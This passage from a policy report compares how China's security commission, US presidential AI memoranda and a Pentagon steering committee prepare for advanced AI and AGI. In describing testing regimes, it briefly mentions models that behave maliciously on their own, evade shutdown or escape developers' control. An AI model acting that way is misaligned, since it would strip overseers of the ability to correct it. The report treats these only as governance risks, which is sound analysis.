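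At the commission's first meeting, Xi set out the party's "holistic approach to national security", which treats foreign and domestic threats as a single subject. The approach has since been extended to AI. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, summarises a December 2024 essay by an official at a research centre devoted to the concept, part of a think tank with close ties to the security services. He called AI the newest and most prominent field of national security. The dangers he listed included deepfakes, cyberattacks, social disruption and developing AI more slowly than other countries, but he did not explicitly discuss losing control of an AI system. Such a broad concept makes it easy to put AI on the commission's agenda, but it leaves unclear which risks an agenda item on "AI security" would cover.

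### From one clause to a five-year plan

Xinhua's official account of the 2023 meeting, *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), has a single clause on AI, which says the commission wanted to "improve security governance of network data and artificial intelligence". The commission also told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios" and adopted guidelines for a system to monitor security risks and give early warning of them, but both measures concerned national security in general. Bloomberg reported the meeting as the latest call to tighten Beijing's grip on information networks.

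On July 18, 2024, the Central Committee adopted a decision on reform at a meeting it holds every few years to set economic and political policy. According to China Media Project (2024), the decision included plans for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Committee did not explain what this system would supervise or who would run it. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, noted that the decision had a section on national security, which the equivalent 2013 document lacked.

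Two more steps followed within four days in February 2025. The government replaced its 2005 National Emergency Response Plan and added AI safety to the risks that officials must monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and unusual movements in financial markets. The Politburo then held a study session on "constructing a safer China". At these meetings, members hear a lecture and Xi gives a speech. Concordia AI reported that this session put AI under public security, along with natural disasters, industrial accidents and food safety.

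The Politburo devoted a study session to AI on April 25, 2025, its first since 2018. Most of Xi's speech was about catching up in chips and software and putting AI to work in industry. But he also said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and he told officials to build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". The quotations are from a Georgetown University translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

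Much the same phrase reappears in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan, including a goal of "exploring pathways towards AGI development". The term AGI had hardly appeared in a major national document since 2023, and the Chinese words can also mean "general-purpose AI". The government therefore treats AGI as something to develop, while its promises of monitoring and emergency response apply to AI as a whole. The only dangers the planners named were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

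Xi was more direct that July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, although his own commission had taken up AI three years earlier. His complaint is close to the argument that security councils intensify the rivalry between the United States and China when they take up AI.

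### How a leader's sentence becomes a standard

Xi and the Politburo speak in general terms and leave other bodies to interpret them. For AI, the main one is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which began by policing online content and later gained powers over cybersecurity and data. The CAC is also the office of a separate party commission on cyberspace. According to the Asia Society, Xi handed leadership of that commission to Cai Qi in 2023. If so, Cai, a deputy head of the security commission, also oversees the AI regulator. That would give the security commission a short route to the people who write the rules, though no published document describes it.

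The events that followed the July 2024 decision illustrate this process. On August 12 the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, told Xinhua what the decision meant for his agency. The tasks he listed included developing safety standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. In September TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, published an AI Safety Governance Framework. Four months later it circulated a draft list of 24 current and future standards to implement the framework, some of them on loss of control. A second version of the framework followed in September 2025, and ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. It also issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI that month.

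This is fast compared with the British and American cases, but the timing makes the link between the decision and the framework look more direct than it was. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that TC260 said it wrote the first framework to implement a diplomatic initiative on AI governance, which Xi had launched in October 2023, before the decision. Zhuang's interview is evidence that the decision also mattered, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

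Policy ideas also reach the leadership from below, and Xi may have been endorsing work that experts and officials had already begun. The Politburo's phrase about monitoring, warning and emergency response resembles language in 2021 ethics guidelines and in the emergency plan issued two months before the session. A contributor to ChinaTalk (2025) thought the phrase echoed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and laboratories that had proposed warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

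The more severe dangers tend to be left out when plans become rules. The January 2025 list of standards to be written included loss of control, but the first national standards on AI security, completed a few months later, dealt with current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. The emergency guide sorts incidents into ten categories, and MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) gives content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks as examples. The legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 but created no new duties for developers, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains.

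### What "AI security" means

Part of the disagreement arises because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The same phrase can therefore refer to an AI system that escapes its developers' control, a hacked data centre or a chatbot that discusses a forbidden political subject. Translators have to choose one English word, and a reader may assume that "AI safety" in an official Chinese document means what AI researchers in San Francisco mean by it.

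Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Chinese leaders are starting to take severe risks seriously. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the April 2025 session, he called Xi's words the Chinese leader's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far. The second version of the TC260 framework supports his view. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, lists human control first in an appendix of principles, and proposes "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer judge that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for Chinese ministries and companies, which makes it harder to dismiss as diplomacy.

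Helen Toner of Georgetown University, writing in the same forum, was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The official account of the session did not mention large language models, AGI or superintelligence, and the invited lecturer was a specialist in computer vision. Two Concordia AI researchers agreed that Xi had not named any specific danger. They thought it plausible, but unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed the most severe dangers.

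The strongest evidence for the political reading is in China's binding AI regulations. Sheehan and Singer write that the main purpose of these rules has been to control politically sensitive content, and they do not expect that to change. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in the CAC's magazine. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he warned that hostile forces were using AI to spread political rumours, which threatened China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also discussed hacking, espionage, foreign technology controls and war. China Daily's account does not mention AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

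Even so, the leadership does not seem very alarmed by AI as a political threat. After the Politburo held a session on governing the internet in November 2025, the Georgetown translators of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) concluded that Xi saw AI more as a help than as a danger to the party's control of the internet. If they are right, fear of online dissent cannot fully explain why he called the risks of AI unprecedented.

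The two readings are also compatible. As Sheehan and Singer note, a party that wants to control everything important has its own reasons to fear a machine that nobody controls. The two concerns may still get different amounts of effort, but severe risks seem to get some, and perhaps more than before. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. *AI Safety in China* headlines from September 2026 reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, and that TC260 had issued a third version of its framework.

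The approval process for new models would be much better evidence of what China means by "AI security" than more speeches would. Chinese leaders have been calling for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI since 2018, but that could mean censorship alone or something broader. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) reports that companies must already give the CAC access to a model before release, and that both provincial and national officials have to approve it. If the CAC began testing for help with biological weapons or for attempts to evade shutdown, and held back a model that had passed every political check, it would be hard to argue that "AI security" meant only censorship.

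Emergency drills would also help test the political reading. In March 2026 Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed regular AI emergency drills involving several departments. A drill about a flood of deepfakes would fit the political reading, unlike one about AI agents spreading through the power grid. Chen wants a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and the risks it is built to detect would provide similar evidence. The government could keep all of this secret, so a lack of public evidence would not prove that nobody was preparing.

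### The four questions

Xi himself heads the commission, but the party has not publicly named anyone below him as responsible for severe AI risks. The CAC, the industry ministry, the planning agency and the Ministry of State Security share responsibility for them. Chen was still asking for closer coordination among departments in September 2026, more than three years after the commission's meeting, which suggests that no single body was in charge.

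There is no published review cycle either. The nearest equivalent is TC260's revision of its framework every September since 2024, though no rule requires it. A yearly revision suits AGI better than the five years between national plans or the twenty between emergency plans. But the framework and the standards are addressed to ministries and companies, and it is not known whether anyone writes a regular assessment of AI for the commission.

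A ministry that ignored the five-year plan's passages on AI risk could face consequences, because such plans influence budgets and officials' careers, as Concordia AI explains. But the planners set numerical targets for AI's contribution to the economy, such as industrial output of more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. An official who has to choose between growth and a promise of early warning that has no such target will probably choose growth.

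Secrecy makes the commission hard to compare with the other councils. A public inquiry could establish that Oliver Letwin's subcommittee in London last met in February 2017. If the Chinese commission had not discussed AI since May 2023, nobody outside the party would know. It has also had only one chairman, so there is no evidence of whether AI would stay on its agenda under another.

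## The US AI memoranda of 2024 and 2026

The United States has published both of its presidential memoranda on AI and national security, apart from classified annexes, so anyone can compare them clause by clause. China's security commission keeps its papers secret. In the October 2024 memorandum, President Joe Biden ordered tests of advanced AI models and told the agencies responsible to report to him every year through the national security adviser. This is the closest the US National Security Council has come to taking responsibility for AGI preparedness. In June 2026, Donald Trump replaced the memorandum with one that gives the adviser very few duties.

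### Technology posts on the council's staff

Biden's first changes were to the staff. In January 2021 his team created the post of deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, according to the Biden-Harris transition's *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members*. The post went to Anne Neuberger, who ran cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service. Tarun Chhabra, who studied technology and security at Georgetown University, became senior director for technology and national security, according to the American Presidency Project. Biden was also the first president to make the director of the White House science office a regular member of the council. But Bellinger (2021), in *National Security Memorandum 2*, noted that the director would join the Principals and Deputies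 Committees, where most of the council's work happens, only when the issue called for it.

None of these posts came with a fixed duty on AI. China was a higher priority at first, and Chhabra's team was one of many that had to include it in their work, according to Axios' *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy* (2021). The AI duty came from Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required a national security memorandum on AI.

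The result, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), was nearly 40 pages long and dealt mainly with "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that officials told CSIS the memorandum was directly inspired by early Cold War strategy papers such as NSC 68. NSM-25 took effect at once, whereas NSC 68 had waited months for the president's approval. But Biden signed NSM-25 on October 24, 2024, twelve days before his party lost the presidential election.

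### The clauses of NSM-25

The clause that matters most for AGI is about testing. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office now called CAISI, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The institute had to find out whether a model could:

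1. help with offensive cyber operations;
2. speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
3. carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
4. automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities.

The last two come close to what AGI planners worry about. A model that behaves maliciously without instructions is an early form of RAND's "artificial entity", and automated AI development is one of the thresholds that researchers have proposed in place of the term AGI. Biden's version of that threshold covers only the automated building of dangerous models, and he attached no number to it.

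The institute had to report any risks it found to the adviser and the company, but the memorandum did not require the adviser to act on them. If a test had shown a model building dangerous successors on its own, the adviser could have convened the principals immediately or done nothing. The tests also depended on companies agreeing to them.

Other agencies took on the subjects that require secrecy. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of how much a model could help an attacker break into computer systems. The Energy Department, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, had to complete a first evaluation of a model's nuclear and radiological knowledge within 30 days of receiving the model. Agencies that ran or paid for safety tests had to share the results with the institute within 30 days.

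Biden then required yearly reports to the president through the adviser. In its report, the institute had to summarise its test findings, judge whether the models needed safeguards and whether those safeguards worked, and assess the testing methods. The last requirement is unusually good, because a president who read that a model had passed would also learn how much to trust the test. The Energy Department had to submit a similar report on nuclear risks and recommend whether to take corrective action. The heads of seven departments and agencies also had to report on all their tasks under the memorandum every year for at least five years.

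The AI National Security Coordination Group brought together the chief AI officers of eleven departments and agencies, and those of the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence chaired it. Its task was to make the rules for buying, approving and using AI on military and intelligence systems more consistent, not to pull this work together. The Commerce Department, which housed the AI Safety Institute, was not among the eleven.

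Most duties of the council's own committees also concerned the government's use of AI. The Deputies Committee had to approve a framework of rules for security agencies and review it "periodically". The adviser had to hold a meeting at least once a year to align departments' AI guidance on matters such as training, accreditation and risk management. Biden did not mention AGI in the memorandum, and wrote only that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose".

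### Which duties agencies carried out

Biden did not require agencies to publish their yearly reports, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the agencies wrote them. The framework is the clearest example of a requirement that was met, because the White House published it on the same day as the memorandum. One of its rules prohibited agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

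Model testing also continued under both presidents. A senior Biden official described NSM-25 to CSIS as "a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute", which already had testing agreements with companies. After the change of government, the institute was renamed CAISI and went on to evaluate foreign models such as DeepSeek V4. According to Horizon, the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced new agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These evaluations and agreements are good evidence that the government kept its ability to test models, but not that anyone sent the president a yearly report.

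Only two of the dated tasks in the memorandum's public text fell due while Biden was in office. Both were to form groups of officials, one on procurement and the other the Coordination Group. The next deadline was January 22, 2025, the third day of Trump's term. By then the council's staff was supposed to have helped review the country's intelligence priorities for threats to the American AI industry. The first yearly reports were due on July 21.

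### The staff cuts of 2025

On January 22, the day that review was due, the White House told 160 career officials on loan to the council to clear their desks. *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the numbers. Curlee is not a neutral witness, because she was the council's acting senior director for intelligence programmes until the White House dismissed her in April.

The April dismissals also included David Feith, whom Trump had appointed to the technology post Chhabra once held. They followed a meeting between Trump and Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, according to *Trump purges several national security advisers* (Camino Gonzalez, 2025). In May, Trump replaced his national security adviser, Mike Waltz, with Marco Rubio, and the White House began halving the council's staff.

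Published figures for the cuts appear to conflict, probably because the sources counted different groups of staff. Officials mentioned 350 staff to Axios, while Curlee counts 186 at the end of Biden's term and fewer than 50 policy experts by June 2025. Adams-Smith, a retired diplomat who helped run the council's secretariat under Barack Obama, says some administrations include administrative staff, record keepers and the Situation Room in the total and others do not. Both accounts could be right if the 350 included everyone. The legal limit of 200 professional staff did not prevent the cuts, because Congress set a maximum but no minimum.

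Rubio said the "right-sizing" would return the council to its original purpose. *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup* (Bowman and Ordoñez, 2025) reports that Robert O'Brien, an adviser in Trump's first term, had argued for a policy staff of 60, the number he said Dwight Eisenhower employed. But the Planning Board and the Operations Coordinating Board supported Eisenhower's small staff, while Trump's White House was cutting the lower committees along with the staff. Curlee writes that regular meetings of assistant secretaries never resumed.

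The council recovered somewhat. *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size* (Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak, 2025) reports that Rubio directed the White House to hire more staff later in 2025, so the June low point is a poor guide to the council's strength a year later. But the losses came at a bad time for NSM-25. The memorandum was still in force, and the first yearly reports were due in July at an office that had just lost its technology director and many of the people who might have read them.

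### The order of June 2, 2026

The White House returned to AI in the spring of 2026 because of the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model. Axios reported in May that the National Security Council was involved in the early talks with AI companies. By June, other officials mattered more than the council. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the influence of Bessent, of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and of Ryan Baasch at the National Economic Council.

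*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly, and that drafting an executive order exposed tensions between them. A year earlier, officials had told Axios that Trump's cabinet got on too well to need the council's committees, which exist to settle disputes like this one. Trump signed the order on June 2, after the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

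Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to develop a secret benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must also design a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence.

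He gave the council and its staff no task. The order mentions the adviser once, as one of three officials CISA must consult about its directives and guidance on cyber defence. The order also covers a narrower range of capabilities than NSM-25. Its threshold is based on cyber capabilities, so a model that could automate AI research but was unremarkable at hacking would apparently not meet it.

### NSPM-11

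Three days later, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which cancels NSM-25. He wants military and intelligence agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly and from several suppliers. The models must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and no company may be able, without the government's approval, to switch off or substantially alter a system that soldiers depend on.

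| | NSM-25, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | None for AI as a whole; the AI Safety Institute leads unclassified tests | None for AI as a whole; heads of security agencies |
| Reports to the adviser | Yearly reports on model tests, agencies' progress and coordination | Notices of contract waivers; one strategy to review before publication |
| Scope | Frontier models in industry and government | Mainly AI that security agencies use; also foreign AI and the security of US companies |
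| Deadlines | 30 to 540 days | 90 to 120 days |
| Yearly reviews | Test findings; departments' guidance on using AI | Directive on autonomous weapons; agencies' guidance on using AI |
| Mention of AGI | None | None |

NSPM-11 also has at least two provisions that NSM-25 lacked and that a council preparing for AGI would want. The first is a stronger instruction to study foreign AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), Biden had already made rivals' operations against the American AI industry "a top-tier intelligence priority". Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritize foreign AI that poses a threat, including the technology, its uses and the policies behind it. RAND describes the risk of misjudging a rival's progress, which this instruction would reduce. The public text calls for a strategy for sharing the findings with allies, but not for a regular assessment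 for the council.

The second addition is an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of experts outside government whom agencies could call on. The reserve might supply someone to interpret an alarming test result faster than ordinary hiring would. The personnel office had 120 days, until October 3, to "initiate efforts" to establish the reserve, so it could meet the deadline without recruiting anyone.

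Trump's memorandum is less promising on accidents. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. That is a sensible requirement for products the Pentagon buys, but it does not cover a model that a company is still developing and has not sold. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include malfunctions as well as attacks, but the phrase appears nowhere else in the public text. The classified annex may use it.

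### The argument over the change

The administration argued that NSM-25 slowed the armed forces down. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls it outdated and says it burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dangerously dependent on single suppliers. The complaint about burdens has some merit, because Biden's rules required agencies to keep yearly inventories of high-impact AI, run governance boards and write several overlapping reports. The complaint about suppliers is weaker, because Biden had told his procurement group to give agencies access to a wide range of AI systems.

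That complaint stemmed from a dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, both saw the dispute reflected in the new contract rules. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also found "more continuity than change" in the policy and thought its language on human accountability was sound, but he doubted that people would trust this White House to apply it.

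The privacy group EPIC was harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which accuses the administration of "lip service" to constitutional rights. But *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement by Rocco for another advocacy group, welcomed the updated military policies and the plans to hire more technical experts.

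Observers disagreed about whether US policy had become more or less cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from governance first to adoption first, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two June documents as a more cautious stance. They disagreed because they used different starting points. The administration's memorandum was less cautious than Biden's, but the administration had become more cautious than it was in early 2025, when Trump ordered officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI.

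Horowitz's finding of continuity fits the military's use of AI much better than it fits the council's role, which changed almost entirely. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the new approach brings testing "in-house", away from the civilian standards agency that Biden had relied on. NSPM-11 does not mention the Commerce Department. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director, rather than the national security adviser, review its new testing methods.

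Some of CAISI's supporters objected to its reduced role. OpenAI argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models, and Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote that the capacity to evaluate frontier AI would "only become more critical" (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). The Commerce Department regained some influence within weeks, when it used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. CAISI could also keep testing, but it no longer had a standing instruction to report its findings to the president.

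### How close NSM-25 came to a standing goal

NSM-25 meets two parts of the four-part test well, since it set a yearly cycle and specified what the reports had to contain. It was much weaker on ownership. The reports went through the adviser, but Biden gave nobody the job of reading them together and proposing what the government should do. There was also no consequence for a late report, or for an adviser who passed one on without comment.

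The 1955 missile decision was stronger in one respect, because it required a briefing to the council itself, while the AI reports could reach the president without a meeting. An advantage of NSM-25 was that the institute was testing other people's models, so it had less reason than the Pentagon to make the results look good. The institute could also report more than once a year, which would be necessary if the shortest AGI forecasts were right.

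NSPM-11 works less well as a goal for AGI preparedness, which was not its purpose. Agencies must review their guidance and the weapons directive every year, but most of the other products are one-off documents due in September or October 2026. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless an agency head grants a waiver of up to a year, but there is no penalty for officials who skip a review.

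Biden had asked agencies for at least five years of progress reports, and Trump cancelled them after nineteen months. Nguyen wants Congress to write the new memorandum's main safeguards into law and fund independent evaluation, so that these do not depend on one president. His list does not include a yearly report to the White House on the test results.

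## The Pentagon's AGI committee required by Congress

Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI by name, which neither Biden nor Trump had done. The order is in section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, less than six months before Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum. It gave the secretary of defense until April 1, 2026, to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of very senior officials. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had met.

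### From Senate bill to law

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee on July 31, 2025, in a bill reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025). Few bills of this kind pass alone, so legislators attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year to set policy for the Pentagon. House and Senate negotiators included a revised version of the committee in the compromise text they published in December 2025, as DefenseScoop reported in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

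The revisions made the committee's mandate more cautious. Rounds had wanted a strategy for adopting AGI, including new ways to pay for it, such as loan guarantees and purchase commitments. The negotiators dropped the financing ideas and asked for "risk-informed" adoption, safeguards against misuse and ways for people to override an AI system. They also required the committee to meet at least once every three months, while Rounds had set no interval. But they took "general" out of the committee's name and removed his definition of AGI.

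### What the law requires

The Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists eleven other members: the deputy heads of the five armed services and of the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can add others from within the department. Together, the members could change what the Pentagon buys and how it trains, which most study groups can't do.

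Congress gave them six tasks:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that approach or reach AGI.
2. Forecast the development of models, chips and other technologies that could lead to AGI.
3. Assess how adversaries may use AI, and whether they are pursuing AGI.
4. Work out how advanced AI in the Pentagon's own networks would affect future commanders.
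5. Develop a strategy for adopting it, with safeguards, resource needs and measurable goals.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and propose defences.

The committee's tasks cover the military balance well but accidents poorly. The override controls in the fifth task are for AI that the Pentagon itself uses. No task mentions an American company losing control of a model it is still developing, the case closest to what happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

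The law defines AI and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. DefenseScoop borrowed a definition from IBM, under which AGI can match people "across any task", a much higher bar than the "most cognitive tasks" in Rounds's bill. The missing definition matters less here than it would in a trigger, because the committee's first task covers anything more advanced than today's systems. Members therefore cannot refuse to start work on the ground that AGI is far away, though they could still choose a definition that makes it look remote. Officials have also lost a natural term for systems beyond the present ones, because federal agencies now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

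Congress also gave the committee no staff or money. In *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that the committee must draw on what the department already has. The arrangement ends on December 31, 2027.

### What is known of the committee

On March 3, 2026, the Republican senator Jim Banks wrote to Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, suggesting six subjects for the committee to study, all concerning China. His office published the letter in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Some of the subjects fill gaps in the law. The six include what Chinese leaders believe about AGI, how the United States could detect a secret AI project, and whether AI that speeds up AI research could give one country a lasting lead. Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days,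 but neither side appears to have said publicly whether it took place.

The April deadline passed without an announcement. On May 14 Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer and a member of the committee by law, testified to a House subcommittee. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) he described targeting software, drone swarms and new data centres, but did not mention the committee or AGI. The omission is weak evidence that the committee had not started work, because the hearing was about current programmes, though he could easily have mentioned it there.

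Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by June 30 that the committee existed. They did not think this was necessarily a bad sign, because the law does not require the Pentagon to tell anyone it has set up the committee. The committee may be meeting in private. If it started on time, it should have met at least twice by October.

Congress set earlier reporting deadlines in other parts of the same act. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each main step in creating a team to assess its AI models, and it had to brief them by August 1 on a task force for AI test environments. With a similar clause in section 1535, Congress would have learned by the summer whether the AGI committee existed.

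### Serious planning or a formality

Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could prove useful or accomplish little. Pentagon programmes compete fiercely for leaders' attention, and a legal deadline can make leaders consider a subject they would otherwise put off. The department has used such committees before to make progress on software and autonomous systems. But busy members could send subordinates, who would have less power to settle disagreements and might aim only to write a report that satisfies Congress. Even if the committee started promptly, it would meet only three or four times before the report was due.

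Events inside the Pentagon since the law passed make the second outcome look more likely. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A committee whose job includes slowing down where necessary will struggle under a secretary who holds that view. TechRadar's *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has also praised the use of AI to draft the reports that Congress requires, saying it could cut 200 hours of staff work to five. That may be harmless for a routine report, but a committee like this one exists largely so that people spend time arguing over the draft.

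An older Pentagon body, the Responsible AI Working Council, also has a discouraging record. It has brought officials together since 2021 to discuss the safe use of AI, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the officials running it had other priorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. During the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with. Stanley's office, which runs the council, had filled three of its ten posts for this work by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The AGI committee has a meeting schedule fixed by law, which the council lacked, but it would probably need help from the same understaffed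 office.

The report should show whether officials planned seriously or only met the formal requirement. The law requires measurable goals and an estimate of the people, money and infrastructure needed, which would be hard to write without real planning. The unclassified part must be public, but a thin public report would be harder to judge because the best material could be in a classified annex.

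### The Harrigan amendment

In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed adding a more permanent "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the fiscal 2027 defence act. His text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have put the initiative under the chief digital and AI officer. The initiative would have sorted AGI into tiers by capability, run exercises on possible crises, and written plans for responding to them with AI companies and the owners of large computing clusters. It would also have looked for gaps in the department's legal powers and staff.

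| | Senate bill 2604 | Section 1535 | Harrigan amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| In charge | Deputy secretary and vice chairman | Deputy secretary and vice chairman | Chief digital and AI officer |
| Definition of AGI | Matches people on most cognitive tasks | None | Matches human experts in many fields |
| Meetings | No interval set | At least every three months | No interval set |
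| Crisis exercises and plans | No | No | Yes |
| Reports to Congress | One | One | Yearly, after a first report within 180 days |
| End date | December 2027 | December 2027 | None set |

Harrigan's version comes closer than section 1535 to passing the test of a standing goal. It has an owner, a yearly cycle and required products, and the office would have had to explain to Congress every benchmark it missed. Its weakness is the choice of Stanley as owner, because his main job is to get AI to soldiers quickly and he ranks well below the deputy secretary. Harrigan also asked for a study of a secret, Pentagon-led project to build AGI, which goes far beyond preparedness and may have lost him support.

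Harrigan's amendment seems to have failed. He wanted his section in title II, which covers research and development, but the contents list for that title has no section on AGI in the final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House Rules Committee, 2026), dated December 8. It does list a pilot programme on data security tools for AI systems. Negotiators could have put some of his ideas elsewhere in the bill. Earlier House and Senate drafts also covered the narrower subjects of autonomous weapons and the reporting of AI incidents within the department, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

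### The new Congress

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, about four weeks before the report is due. Mainly, they gain the power to set hearings and issue subpoenas. In the minority they have had to rely largely on requests, such as a July 2026 letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) questioned the Pentagon about its contracts to put commercial AI on classified networks. Jack Reed and Adam Smith, the senior Democrats on the two Armed Services committees, would normally become chairs, and either could then call the deputy secretary to explain a late or empty report.

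The report will arrive at an awkward time, though, when new chairs are hiring staff and organising subcommittees, and they may care more about the Iran war or autonomous weapons. The two senators who have shown the most public interest in the AGI committee, Rounds and Banks, will be in the minority. In May Banks wrote to five senior officials, including Marco Rubio, about the security risks of advanced AI, and in June he urged the administration to consider AI that improves itself without human help, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). If a Democratic chair worked with him, the committee would be less likely to become one party's project, a status that seems to have hurt the pandemic office.

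Basumallik and colleagues think Congress could do the most good after January, because the committee will then have eleven months left and nothing more to deliver. Hearings could push the committee to turn its findings into training, budgets and tested plans. Congress could also extend the committee in the next defence act, but the act would have to become law before the end of 2027, either with Trump's signature or by overriding his veto. Without an extension, the committee would close in the same year that the AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

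### What a law can require of a department

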